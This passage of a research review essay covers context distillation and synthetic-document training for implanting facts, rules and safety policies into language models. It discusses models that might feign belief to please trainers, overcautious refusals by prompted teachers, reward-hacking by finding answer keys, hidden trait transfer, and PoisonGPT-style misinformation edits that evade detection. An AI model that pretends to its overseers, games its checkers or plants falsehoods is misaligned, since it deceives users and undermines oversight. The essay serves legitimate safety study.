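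Samuel Marks, one of Wang's co-authors, has pointed out that the documents look like web pages rather than answers from a chat assistant, so an assistant that asserts the claim after training on them has not just learned to repeat a reply. Distillation on questions and answers, by contrast, trains the replies directly. Slocum and colleagues tested an intermediate method, ordinary fine-tuning on invented conversations in which the assistant states the false fact. This worked as well as documents when the loss covered both sides of the conversation, but less well when it covered only the assistant's side, as it usually does in distillation on questions.

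Training on documents also has side effects. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell whether people, places and things were real or fictional. Slocum and colleagues compared a model's activations on unrelated web pages before and after training. The difference still encoded the implanted fact, and when they amplified the difference, the model wrote text resembling its training documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) attributes such traces to training on a narrow range of text. A transfer set about a single fact is also narrow, so distillation may well leave similar traces.

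### Using the fact

Slocum and colleagues tested generality in three ways. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the tests were:

- a practical task that involves the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven
- a question about a consequence, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment
- a Fermi estimate, or rough calculation, of a quantity that depends on the fact through several steps, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens.

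Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that did not clearly fit either.

Prompting and document training did well on these tests, except on egregious facts in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. The edited model could learn one aspect of a story without connecting it to the rest, partly because the story had been cut into sentences short enough for the method. Training on paraphrases of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for indirect ones. Gao and colleagues found something similar in distillation, where training on direct questions taught student models to recall a fact but not to reason with it.

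### Defending the fact

Slocum and colleagues tested robustness by challenging the model in several ways. In one test, they used a system prompt to tell it, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the error in a text that stated the false fact. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns.

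Under this pressure, the prompted model often gave up its claim. When warned that it had learned something false, it correctly said that Kansas voters had defeated the amendment. The warning was untrue for this model, which had not been fine-tuned on the false fact. Given the same warning, the model trained on documents answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, "according to verified information". In debates, models trained on documents often tried to persuade their opponent.

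The edited models were inconsistent about the egregious facts. The model that had learned the cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Longer reasoning did little to weaken the beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on six of the facts and made it think for up to about 1,200 tokens, with instructions to look for contradictions. None of their four ways of lengthening the reasoning consistently weakened the beliefs, and the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Beyond 1,200 tokens it only repeated itself. Newer models can reason usefully for far longer, so this result may not hold for them. Slocum and colleagues suggest that developers have not trained models to question what they believe.

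Strong evidence in the prompt did weaken the beliefs. When a search tool returned the true account, models trained on documents often accepted it. The unedited model also often accepted the false account when the tool returned it, so accepting a search result shows little about how firmly a model held its earlier view. It still matters in practice, because an edited model with web access will encounter pages that contradict the edit.

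### Representing the fact as true

A model might learn to act as if a claim were true while still representing it as false, so Slocum and colleagues also examined the model's activations. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on activations from 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects, then applied it to the implanted facts. An edit passed if the probe labelled the false version true and the true version false.

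Prompting and document training both passed for all but the most egregious facts. By this measure the prompted model believed its premise, although it dropped the same premise in argument. The result may depend on the model and the wording of the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger instead used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they push the model towards. They put false facts in the system prompt of an unedited Qwen3-8B model and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lens readings. These words appeared much more often than when the prompt contained no fact. Most of the readings came from text that another model had written, which could itself have triggered these words, but the results were similar when Qwen only read the prompt.

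Slocum and colleagues then gave the edits a harder probing test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts into one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. The probes detected most of the false facts but missed all those about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events, which suggests that no single direction in the model's activations marks the missed facts as false.

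Even when a probe identifies a fact as false, the model may still believe it. The probe relied partly on features for surprising and unusual things, and the synthetic documents use words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. It also relied on features for hypothetical scenarios. This is more troubling because it suggests that the model may store some implanted facts much as it stores "what if" questions.

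In all the tests, the plausibility of a false fact strongly affected whether the edit succeeded. Slocum and colleagues measured how probable the unedited model found the false version compared with the true one. On most measures, this relative probability explained about 60% of the variation in success between facts (an $r^2$ near 0.6). The model's rating of a fact's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted success much less well. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would probably count as egregious, so a method that can implant a false election result may still fail to implant this claim.

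### Roger's test

Fabien Roger, who worked with Wang on the method, accepts behavioural tests as decent evidence of belief in weak models, which are unlikely to work out in passing that a fact is false. He objects to relying on them for a powerful model that understands its situation, because it could recognize what its trainers want and give the same answers as a model that believed the fact.

He proposes a stricter test:

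1. Teach the model 100 false facts.
2. Train it to tell true from false using 50 of them.
3. See whether it can detect the other 50.

The training gives the model a strong incentive to use any information it has that distinguishes the implanted facts from real ones, and Roger expects a few examples to be enough to elicit its best performance. If it still can't detect the other 50, it was probably not pretending when it behaved well in other tests. If each of the 50 questions pairs an implanted fact with a real one, guessing would get 25 right on average, and 33 or more less than 2% of the time.

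The test needs true facts implanted in the same way. Otherwise the model could pass by recognizing what it had learned recently, whether or not it believed it. The probes in *Believe It or Not* work similarly but can use only linear features of the activations, whereas training the whole model can use anything in it. Roger expected the models of Wang and colleagues to fail his test. Slocum's results are consistent with this for most facts, but not for the most plausible ones.

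*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more generally that testing whether training on documents has implanted a belief requires the same methods as testing for any other belief in a model, and that those methods are uncertain. A model may be playing a role, or it may hold a belief in one context and not in another.

### Does a doubtful teacher produce a doubtful student?

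None of these belief-depth tests included a distilled model. Slocum and colleagues cite Padmanabhan and colleagues, but group that work with methods that train on paraphrases and leave it out of the comparison. The nearest evidence comes from CODE, whose student models seldom refuted themselves even when a prompt included the old answer. However, those tests didn't include multi-turn arguments with the students, and no one examined their activations.

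Prompted models give up their premise when challenged. The student copies a prompted teacher, so it may seem that the student should give up the premise too, but this is only an inference.

The distillation objective supports this because it trains the student to match the teacher on every input, including a user's challenges. If the transfer set includes challenges and the teacher behaves like the IKE model in Ma's test, a student that matches it perfectly will stand by the new fact in about 1% of cases when challenged. The teacher can also express doubt in its ordinary answers. When the unedited Qwen model in Sutradhar and Roger's experiments went along with a false fact in its prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. Gao and colleagues saw students pick up such reservations from a teacher's written reasoning.

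But most transfer sets contain no challenges, so the student isn't trained on how the teacher reacts to one. The teacher's premise is a sentence in its context, which a user's doubt can outweigh. The student has no such sentence, so its response to a challenge depends on how far training has changed its old knowledge.

One of Slocum's experiments bears on this indirectly. Every training document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Models trained on these documents believed the plausible facts almost as firmly as models trained without the notice. The notice mainly weakened belief in the egregious facts.

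In the other experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations under a system prompt which stated that the facts were false and that the model must pretend otherwise. When they removed the prompt, the belief was gone. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its normal answers. Distillation differs because the student trains without the prompt, so it can't tie the new answers to an instruction to pretend. A matching experiment would prompt a teacher to pretend and train a student on its answers without the prompt.

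On balance, the inference is sound for challenges in the transfer set but weak for others. It is more convincing when the student learns from long reasoning, where the teacher's output has room for reservations, than when it learns from short answers.

An experiment could settle the matter. For each fact, the researchers would need two premises that work equally well on plain questions but that the teacher defends to different degrees under challenge, perhaps a bare statement and a story that explains the change. They would distil a student from each, with no challenges in the transfer set, and put teachers and students through the same debates. If $k_T$ and $k_S$ are the shares of debates in which teacher and student keep the new fact, then

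$$\frac{k_{S,1} - k_{S,2}}{k_{T,1} - k_{T,2}}$$

shows how much of the difference between the teachers passed to the students. If the teachers keep the fact in 80% and 20% of debates and the students in 70% and 40%, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near zero would mean that the student's firmness doesn't depend on the teacher's. Because both premises state the same fact, differences in plausibility can't explain the result. A model trained on synthetic documents about the fact would show what level is achievable, and a set of true facts would show how easily the model gives way in general.

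If a student inherits how firmly its teacher believes a fact, editors will need a teacher that believes it more firmly. Sutradhar and Roger built a model that might serve as one. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, and put each document's fact before it in a marked field of the prompt. The aim was for the model to treat any fact in that field as its own knowledge. They counted an answer as a success only if it agreed with the fact and never mentioned the prompt. On simple questions about facts it had not trained on, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and success was lower on facts from public datasets.

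Distilling from such a model should at least produce fewer answers that begin "according to the provided facts". It would not fully solve the problem of users challenging the new fact, because the model still gave way to persistent users more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for following the fact without mentioning the prompt. This improved most scores, but they warn that it trains the model directly on one of their measures of belief, which makes that measure harder to trust. Filtering every hedge out of the teacher's answers raises a similar problem, because the student will sound more certain and its tone will be poor evidence of what it believes.

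## Editing instructions and dispositions instead of facts

The premise in the teacher's prompt can be a fact, an instruction ("Answer in French"), a rule ("Never recommend a dose") or a description of a character. The teacher answers with that text in its prompt, and the student learns to answer the same way without it.

*How model editing could help with the alignment problem* argues that editing has to move from facts to instructions and dispositions if it is to make AI systems safer. Its example is a chatbot whose developers overwrite everything it knows about poisonous mushrooms. If the chatbot is inclined to harm its users, the edit leaves that inclination in place, and the chatbot can still persuade them that foraging is easy and that the warnings are exaggerated.

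An instruction to be polite doesn't contradict anything the model has learned, so the teacher is less likely to abandon it than a false fact. Safety rules are harder to instill because some users try to persuade the model to ignore them.

### The first distilled prompts

In 2021, Askell and colleagues distilled a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without tuning it to any test. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request.

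The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many but not all of the tests. When the researchers had both models continue 1,000 text openings, half of them toxic, both wrote less toxic text than the original model. On the toxic openings, the improvement grew with model size. However, contractors who compared the two models' replies preferred the prompted model's about 53% of the time, which the researchers call weak evidence that distillation made the replies worse. Prompting and distillation both slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a language test. When the researchers also gave the trained models a short prompt, distillation had a much smaller advantage over fine-tuning on the long prompt.

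A year later, Snell and colleagues distilled task instructions, each containing a description of the task, two examples of good answers and two of bad ones. Distillation raised the student's word-overlap score from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher, which had the instruction in its prompt. The student therefore gained about three quarters of the instruction's benefit while processing 11.1 times fewer tokens per question.

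They also tested whether a student can learn from explanations of why an answer is right or wrong. The teacher's prompt included the explanations, and the student's prompt was the same without them. Across ten tasks, the teacher's gain from the explanations and the student's gain from distillation had a correlation of 0.75, which suggests that a student gains where its teacher gains. With only ten tasks, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The researchers had also picked five tasks where explanations helped the teacher most and five where they helped little, which makes a correlation easier to find.

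### System prompts and safety policies

Both of those experiments used models that are now far out of date. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distills system prompts that a program had optimized for two tasks, answering medical exam questions and judging whether a statement is harmful. It compares off-policy and on-policy training from the same prompts. The table shows accuracy on about 500 test questions per task.

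| Task | Model | No prompt | Prompted | Distilled off-policy | Distilled on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical | Qwen-2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Harmful statements | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Harmful statements | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
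| Harmful statements | Qwen-2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

Every student scored higher than the prompted teacher. The students had trained on many questions of the same kind, and they probably learned more from the teacher's consistent habits than from its scattered mistakes. Checkpoint selection may also explain some of the gain. In parallel experiments on mathematics and games, Ye and colleagues kept whichever checkpoint scored highest on the test itself, and doing the same here would have inflated the students' scores. Llama-3.2-3B's score of 30.7% is below chance for a yes-or-no judgement, so that model may mostly have learned to give a usable answer.

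On-policy training did better than off-policy in five of the six comparisons, by 1.1 to 5.3 points. The methods also used different divergences (reverse for on-policy, forward for off-policy), so the source of the text may not explain the whole difference.

A company's safety policy is a more demanding premise. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, start from the written policy alone and have a stronger language model invent requests that would violate it. They then keep the requests on which the policy matters most. For each request, the teacher writes an answer $y_T$ with the policy in its prompt and the student writes $y_S$ without it. The score is

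$$s(x) = \bar\ell_\theta(y_S \mid x) - \bar\ell_\theta(y_T \mid x)$$

where $\bar\ell_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token that the student gives an answer. A high score means the student strongly prefers its own answer to the one the policy calls for. Training on the highest-scoring requests is on-policy, with the reverse divergence.

| Model | Method | Unsafe answers (average of four tests) | Harmless requests answered | General ability |
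|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 19.3 | 92.0 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Policy in the prompt | 8.2 | 68.8 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Fine-tuning on safe answers | 5.6 | 73.2 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Distillation | 4.7 | 90.0 | 24.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 31.5 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Policy in the prompt | 19.3 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Fine-tuning on safe answers | 8.0 | 81.6 | 38.0 |
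| Qwen-2.5-7B | Distillation | 7.0 | 88.8 | 44.6 |

The harmless requests in the table look dangerous, and the prompted Llama model refused many of them. Its student refused far fewer, probably because it trained only on harmful requests, so its training data included none of the teacher's excessive refusals.

The students also resisted manipulation better than their teachers. On Fortress, a set of adversarial requests, Qwen gave unsafe answers 61.0% of the time alone, 43.2% with the policy in its prompt and 15.4% after distillation. Here, a teacher that gave way under challenge didn't produce a student that did so as often, but the parallel with the earlier question about facts is loose. These models already had some training in refusing harmful requests, so distillation strengthened an existing disposition, whereas a false fact has to displace something the model has already learned. Some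 of the invented requests, which varied in wording, may also have resembled the adversarial ones.

Descriptions of character have also been trained into models. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained hand-written "constitutions" for 11 personas into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. This method is less closely related to context distillation, because its distillation stage trains on pairs of better and worse answers instead of matching probabilities, and a further stage fine-tunes the model on generated text in which it reflects on itself.

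### Behaviour the premise doesn't ask for

A premise can change more about the teacher's answers than its author intended. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (2026) describes pilot studies in which a constitution in the prompt made the teacher's answers short and overcautious. Distillation with the reverse divergence then made the student's answers even narrower. The remedy was to fine-tune the teacher before distillation. *EOPSA* (2026) describes a related problem, in which safety guidelines in the prompt change the teacher's style so much that the training signal falls largely on tokens unrelated to safety.

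These findings are in tension with the good results of Wu and colleagues, who used the same divergence. The models, policies and training requests all differed, so it's hard to say which of them explains the different results. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) takes a sensible precaution. It gives the teacher a safety premise when a request is harmful and a premise that encourages helpfulness when it is harmless. It chooses the safety premise by counting how often each candidate turns the teacher's unsafe answer into a safe one. That count is a better guide than the size of the change in the teacher's probabilities, which didn't predict the best student in Tian and colleagues' experiments.

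The student also differs from the prompted model in a way that is easy to miss. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, put the original prompt back in front of students that had learned to do without it. One would expect no effect, or a small improvement. In 8 of 14 configurations the prompt lowered accuracy and often overturned answers the student had got right without it. The loss explains how this can happen, since it constrains only what the student does without the prompt. Wang and colleagues add a penalty for the difference between the student's two answers,

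$$D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

where $c$ is the prompt and the first distribution is held fixed. This made the prompt overturn fewer correct answers in 12 of the 14 configurations, by 7.2 percentage points on average. Nobody in these experiments edited a fact, but the same thing may have happened to Padmanabhan and colleagues' model, which misplaced most neighbouring landmarks when the edit appeared in its prompt after training.

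### Advice strings in place of reinforcement learning

The proposal to distil advice strings is more ambitious than adding a policy, because its author wants it to replace much of the reinforcement learning that now teaches models to reason through long tasks. In that training, a program checks each final answer and rewards the model if the answer passes. If the checker is wrong, or the model passes by finding the answer key, the reward reinforces the mistake or the cheating.

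The alternative has two steps:

1. Search for a text that makes the model do well on a task when it is in the prompt. The search could be automatic, with a language model suggesting changes and a program keeping the versions that score best.
2. Distil that text into the weights with on-policy training, then repeat with other texts for other tasks.

The pressure to score well then shapes the readable text attached to each update instead of shaping the weights directly.

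Ye and colleagues ran an experiment close to this proposal. They had models write general lessons from problems the models had attempted, built 300 lists of such lessons, chose the list that helped most on held-out problems, and distilled it.

| Task | Model | No lessons | Lessons in the prompt | Distilled on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake (a grid game) | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 38.3 |
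| Sokoban (a box-pushing game) | Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 53.9 |

Both steps can evidently work, but the experiment has no comparison with reinforcement learning, and the gain in mathematics is modest. For the search step alone, Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* claims that revising a text in response to detailed feedback beat specialized reinforcement learning in fields such as molecular design. This is the developers' account of their own method, which does not change the model's weights.

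### How much the attached text explains

Reading the text would catch some bad updates, such as a string that tells the model to look for the answer key. But the search keeps whatever scores well with the same automatic checker, so the checker's faults affect which strings get through. A string such as "try every available route to the answer" might lead the model to cheat even though it doesn't mention cheating.

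Some strings are also readable but not understandable. The proposal's example comes from a contest to write a prompt that helps a model decide whether one algebraic equation implies another. The leading entry is a long list of rules. One rule is to answer "false" whenever a certain variable occurs exactly three times on one side of the first equation, with its shallowest occurrence one level down. Anyone can follow this rule, but nothing in the text explains why it should be right. A text can be useful without being accurate, too. One of the lessons Ye and colleagues print for Frozen Lake describes the holes as walls.

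The larger difficulty is that the text describes only one input to the update. Song and Zheng write the general loss for this kind of training as

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\Big[w(s)\, D\big(q(\cdot \mid s^T) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the student's input text, $d$ is the distribution of those texts, $w$ is the weight each one gets, $D$ is the divergence, and $s^T$ is the teacher's version of $s$, with any extra context. The advice string appears only in $s^T$. Training with the same string but a different $d$ produces a different student, as Snell and colleagues' numbered tasks showed.

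The teacher $q$ also matters, because models respond differently to the same text. Ye and colleagues put lessons that helped Qwen3-8B in mathematics into the prompts of two smaller models, which could lower their accuracy. The smaller models improved as students when Qwen3-8B was the teacher, with the lessons in its prompt, so a person could not have predicted both results from the lessons alone.

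The advice string is therefore good evidence of what the trainer intended, but weaker evidence of what the update did. Like a programmer's note on a code change, it helps a reviewer but doesn't replace testing. Having the changed model describe its own change may provide a partial check. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, that makes a model do this. The adapter was trained on 4,660 changes, each of which hid a topic behind a trigger, and it did well on 100 new ones. Comparing its description with the advice string could expose a mismatch, though describing a hidden topic is much easier than describing everything a long policy has changed in a model.

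### Traits passed on through unrelated text

Reading the training text as well as the premise might not be enough to tell what a student will learn. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a student picks up a trait from text that has nothing to do with it. The procedure is context distillation with an unrelated transfer set. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the teacher gets a prompt saying that it loves cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards anything that isn't a number. The student trains on the remaining lists without the prompt, and afterwards names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

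Cloud and colleagues' theory concerns a teacher and student that share an origin. Suppose the teacher's weights are the student's starting weights plus a small change $\Delta$. To a first approximation, one step of matching the teacher's probabilities moves the student by $\eta F \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $F$ is a matrix that depends on the training text. Such a matrix never reverses a direction, so

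$$\Delta^\top (\eta F \Delta) \ge 0$$

If the student and teacher share a starting point, a single training step from there on the teacher's text can't take the student further from the teacher's change in weights, and usually takes it closer, whatever the text is about. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that this guarantee doesn't cover later steps. It also doesn't directly apply to context distillation, where the teacher differs from the student by a prompt rather than by a change in weights.

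Experiments have produced different results on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it fragile: it appeared with LoRA training, was strongest at intermediate ranks (the rank sets how many independent directions the added weights can use), and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the surrounding prompt. After one training run on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, Qwen mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found the effect only with low-rank training.

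Those results are less reassuring for context distillation than they look, because Nief and colleagues trained on the teacher's sampled text, and matching its probabilities transmits much more. *Beyond Owls* (2026) taught a Qwen teacher a numerical prediction task, then had it extend lists of words and answer ordinary instructions, with digits and task-related words filtered out. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities on this text acquired some of the ability, but one trained only on the sampled words did not. This experiment also used LoRA, so it doesn't show that the effect survives full training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments include on-policy matching of probabilities, reports that traits can pass even between models with different starting weights, sizes and architectures. If that holds up, a shared origin makes the transfer easier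 but isn't necessary.

In most edits the teacher and student start as the same model, so the student already has the teacher's ordinary traits. The only new traits it can acquire are those the premise brings out in the teacher, including ones the premise never mentions. Some are easy to see, such as the short, timid answers that followed from a constitution. Others could be hidden. For example, a premise about hard bargaining might also make the teacher contemptuous, and the student could pick up that contempt from polite answers about something else. The cat and wolf experiments don't test for hidden traits, because the premise named the trait outright. An editor can at least look for them before training by comparing the teacher's answers on unrelated matters with and without the premise. When the teacher is a different model, the student may also acquire the teacher's own hidden faults.

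Removing suspicious text from the transfer set may not help. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which traits survived paraphrasing and were even transmitted by text that contradicted them. Constraining the training looks more promising. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026) limits how far the student can move along the direction associated with a trait, which cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. This method requires knowing which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) offers a detector that doesn't, but it assumes that the trait shows up consistently across tasks, and the paper tests it on only one 7-billion-parameter model with rank-8 LoRA.

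### Misuse

The loss doesn't depend on whether the premise is true or the instruction is harmless, so anyone who can edit a model can use the same procedure to implant convincing falsehoods. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* describes the PoisonGPT demonstration, in which researchers edited misinformation into a model and put it on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The edit went undetected until the researchers told Hugging Face.

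The same properties that make an edit effective can make a planted falsehood convincing and hard to detect. If the falsehood propagates well, the model's answers about its consequences will be consistent with it. If the premise includes an invented cause, the model can also give users reasons to believe it, as when Li and colleagues' edited model cited colonial documents for the origin of cricket. Good locality keeps the model's other answers normal, so general tests reveal little. Li and colleagues needed under ten minutes on a consumer graphics card for one edit, so almost anyone with the model's weights could use the method. The premise is readable text, but that doesn't protect users here because a malicious editor has no reason to publish it.
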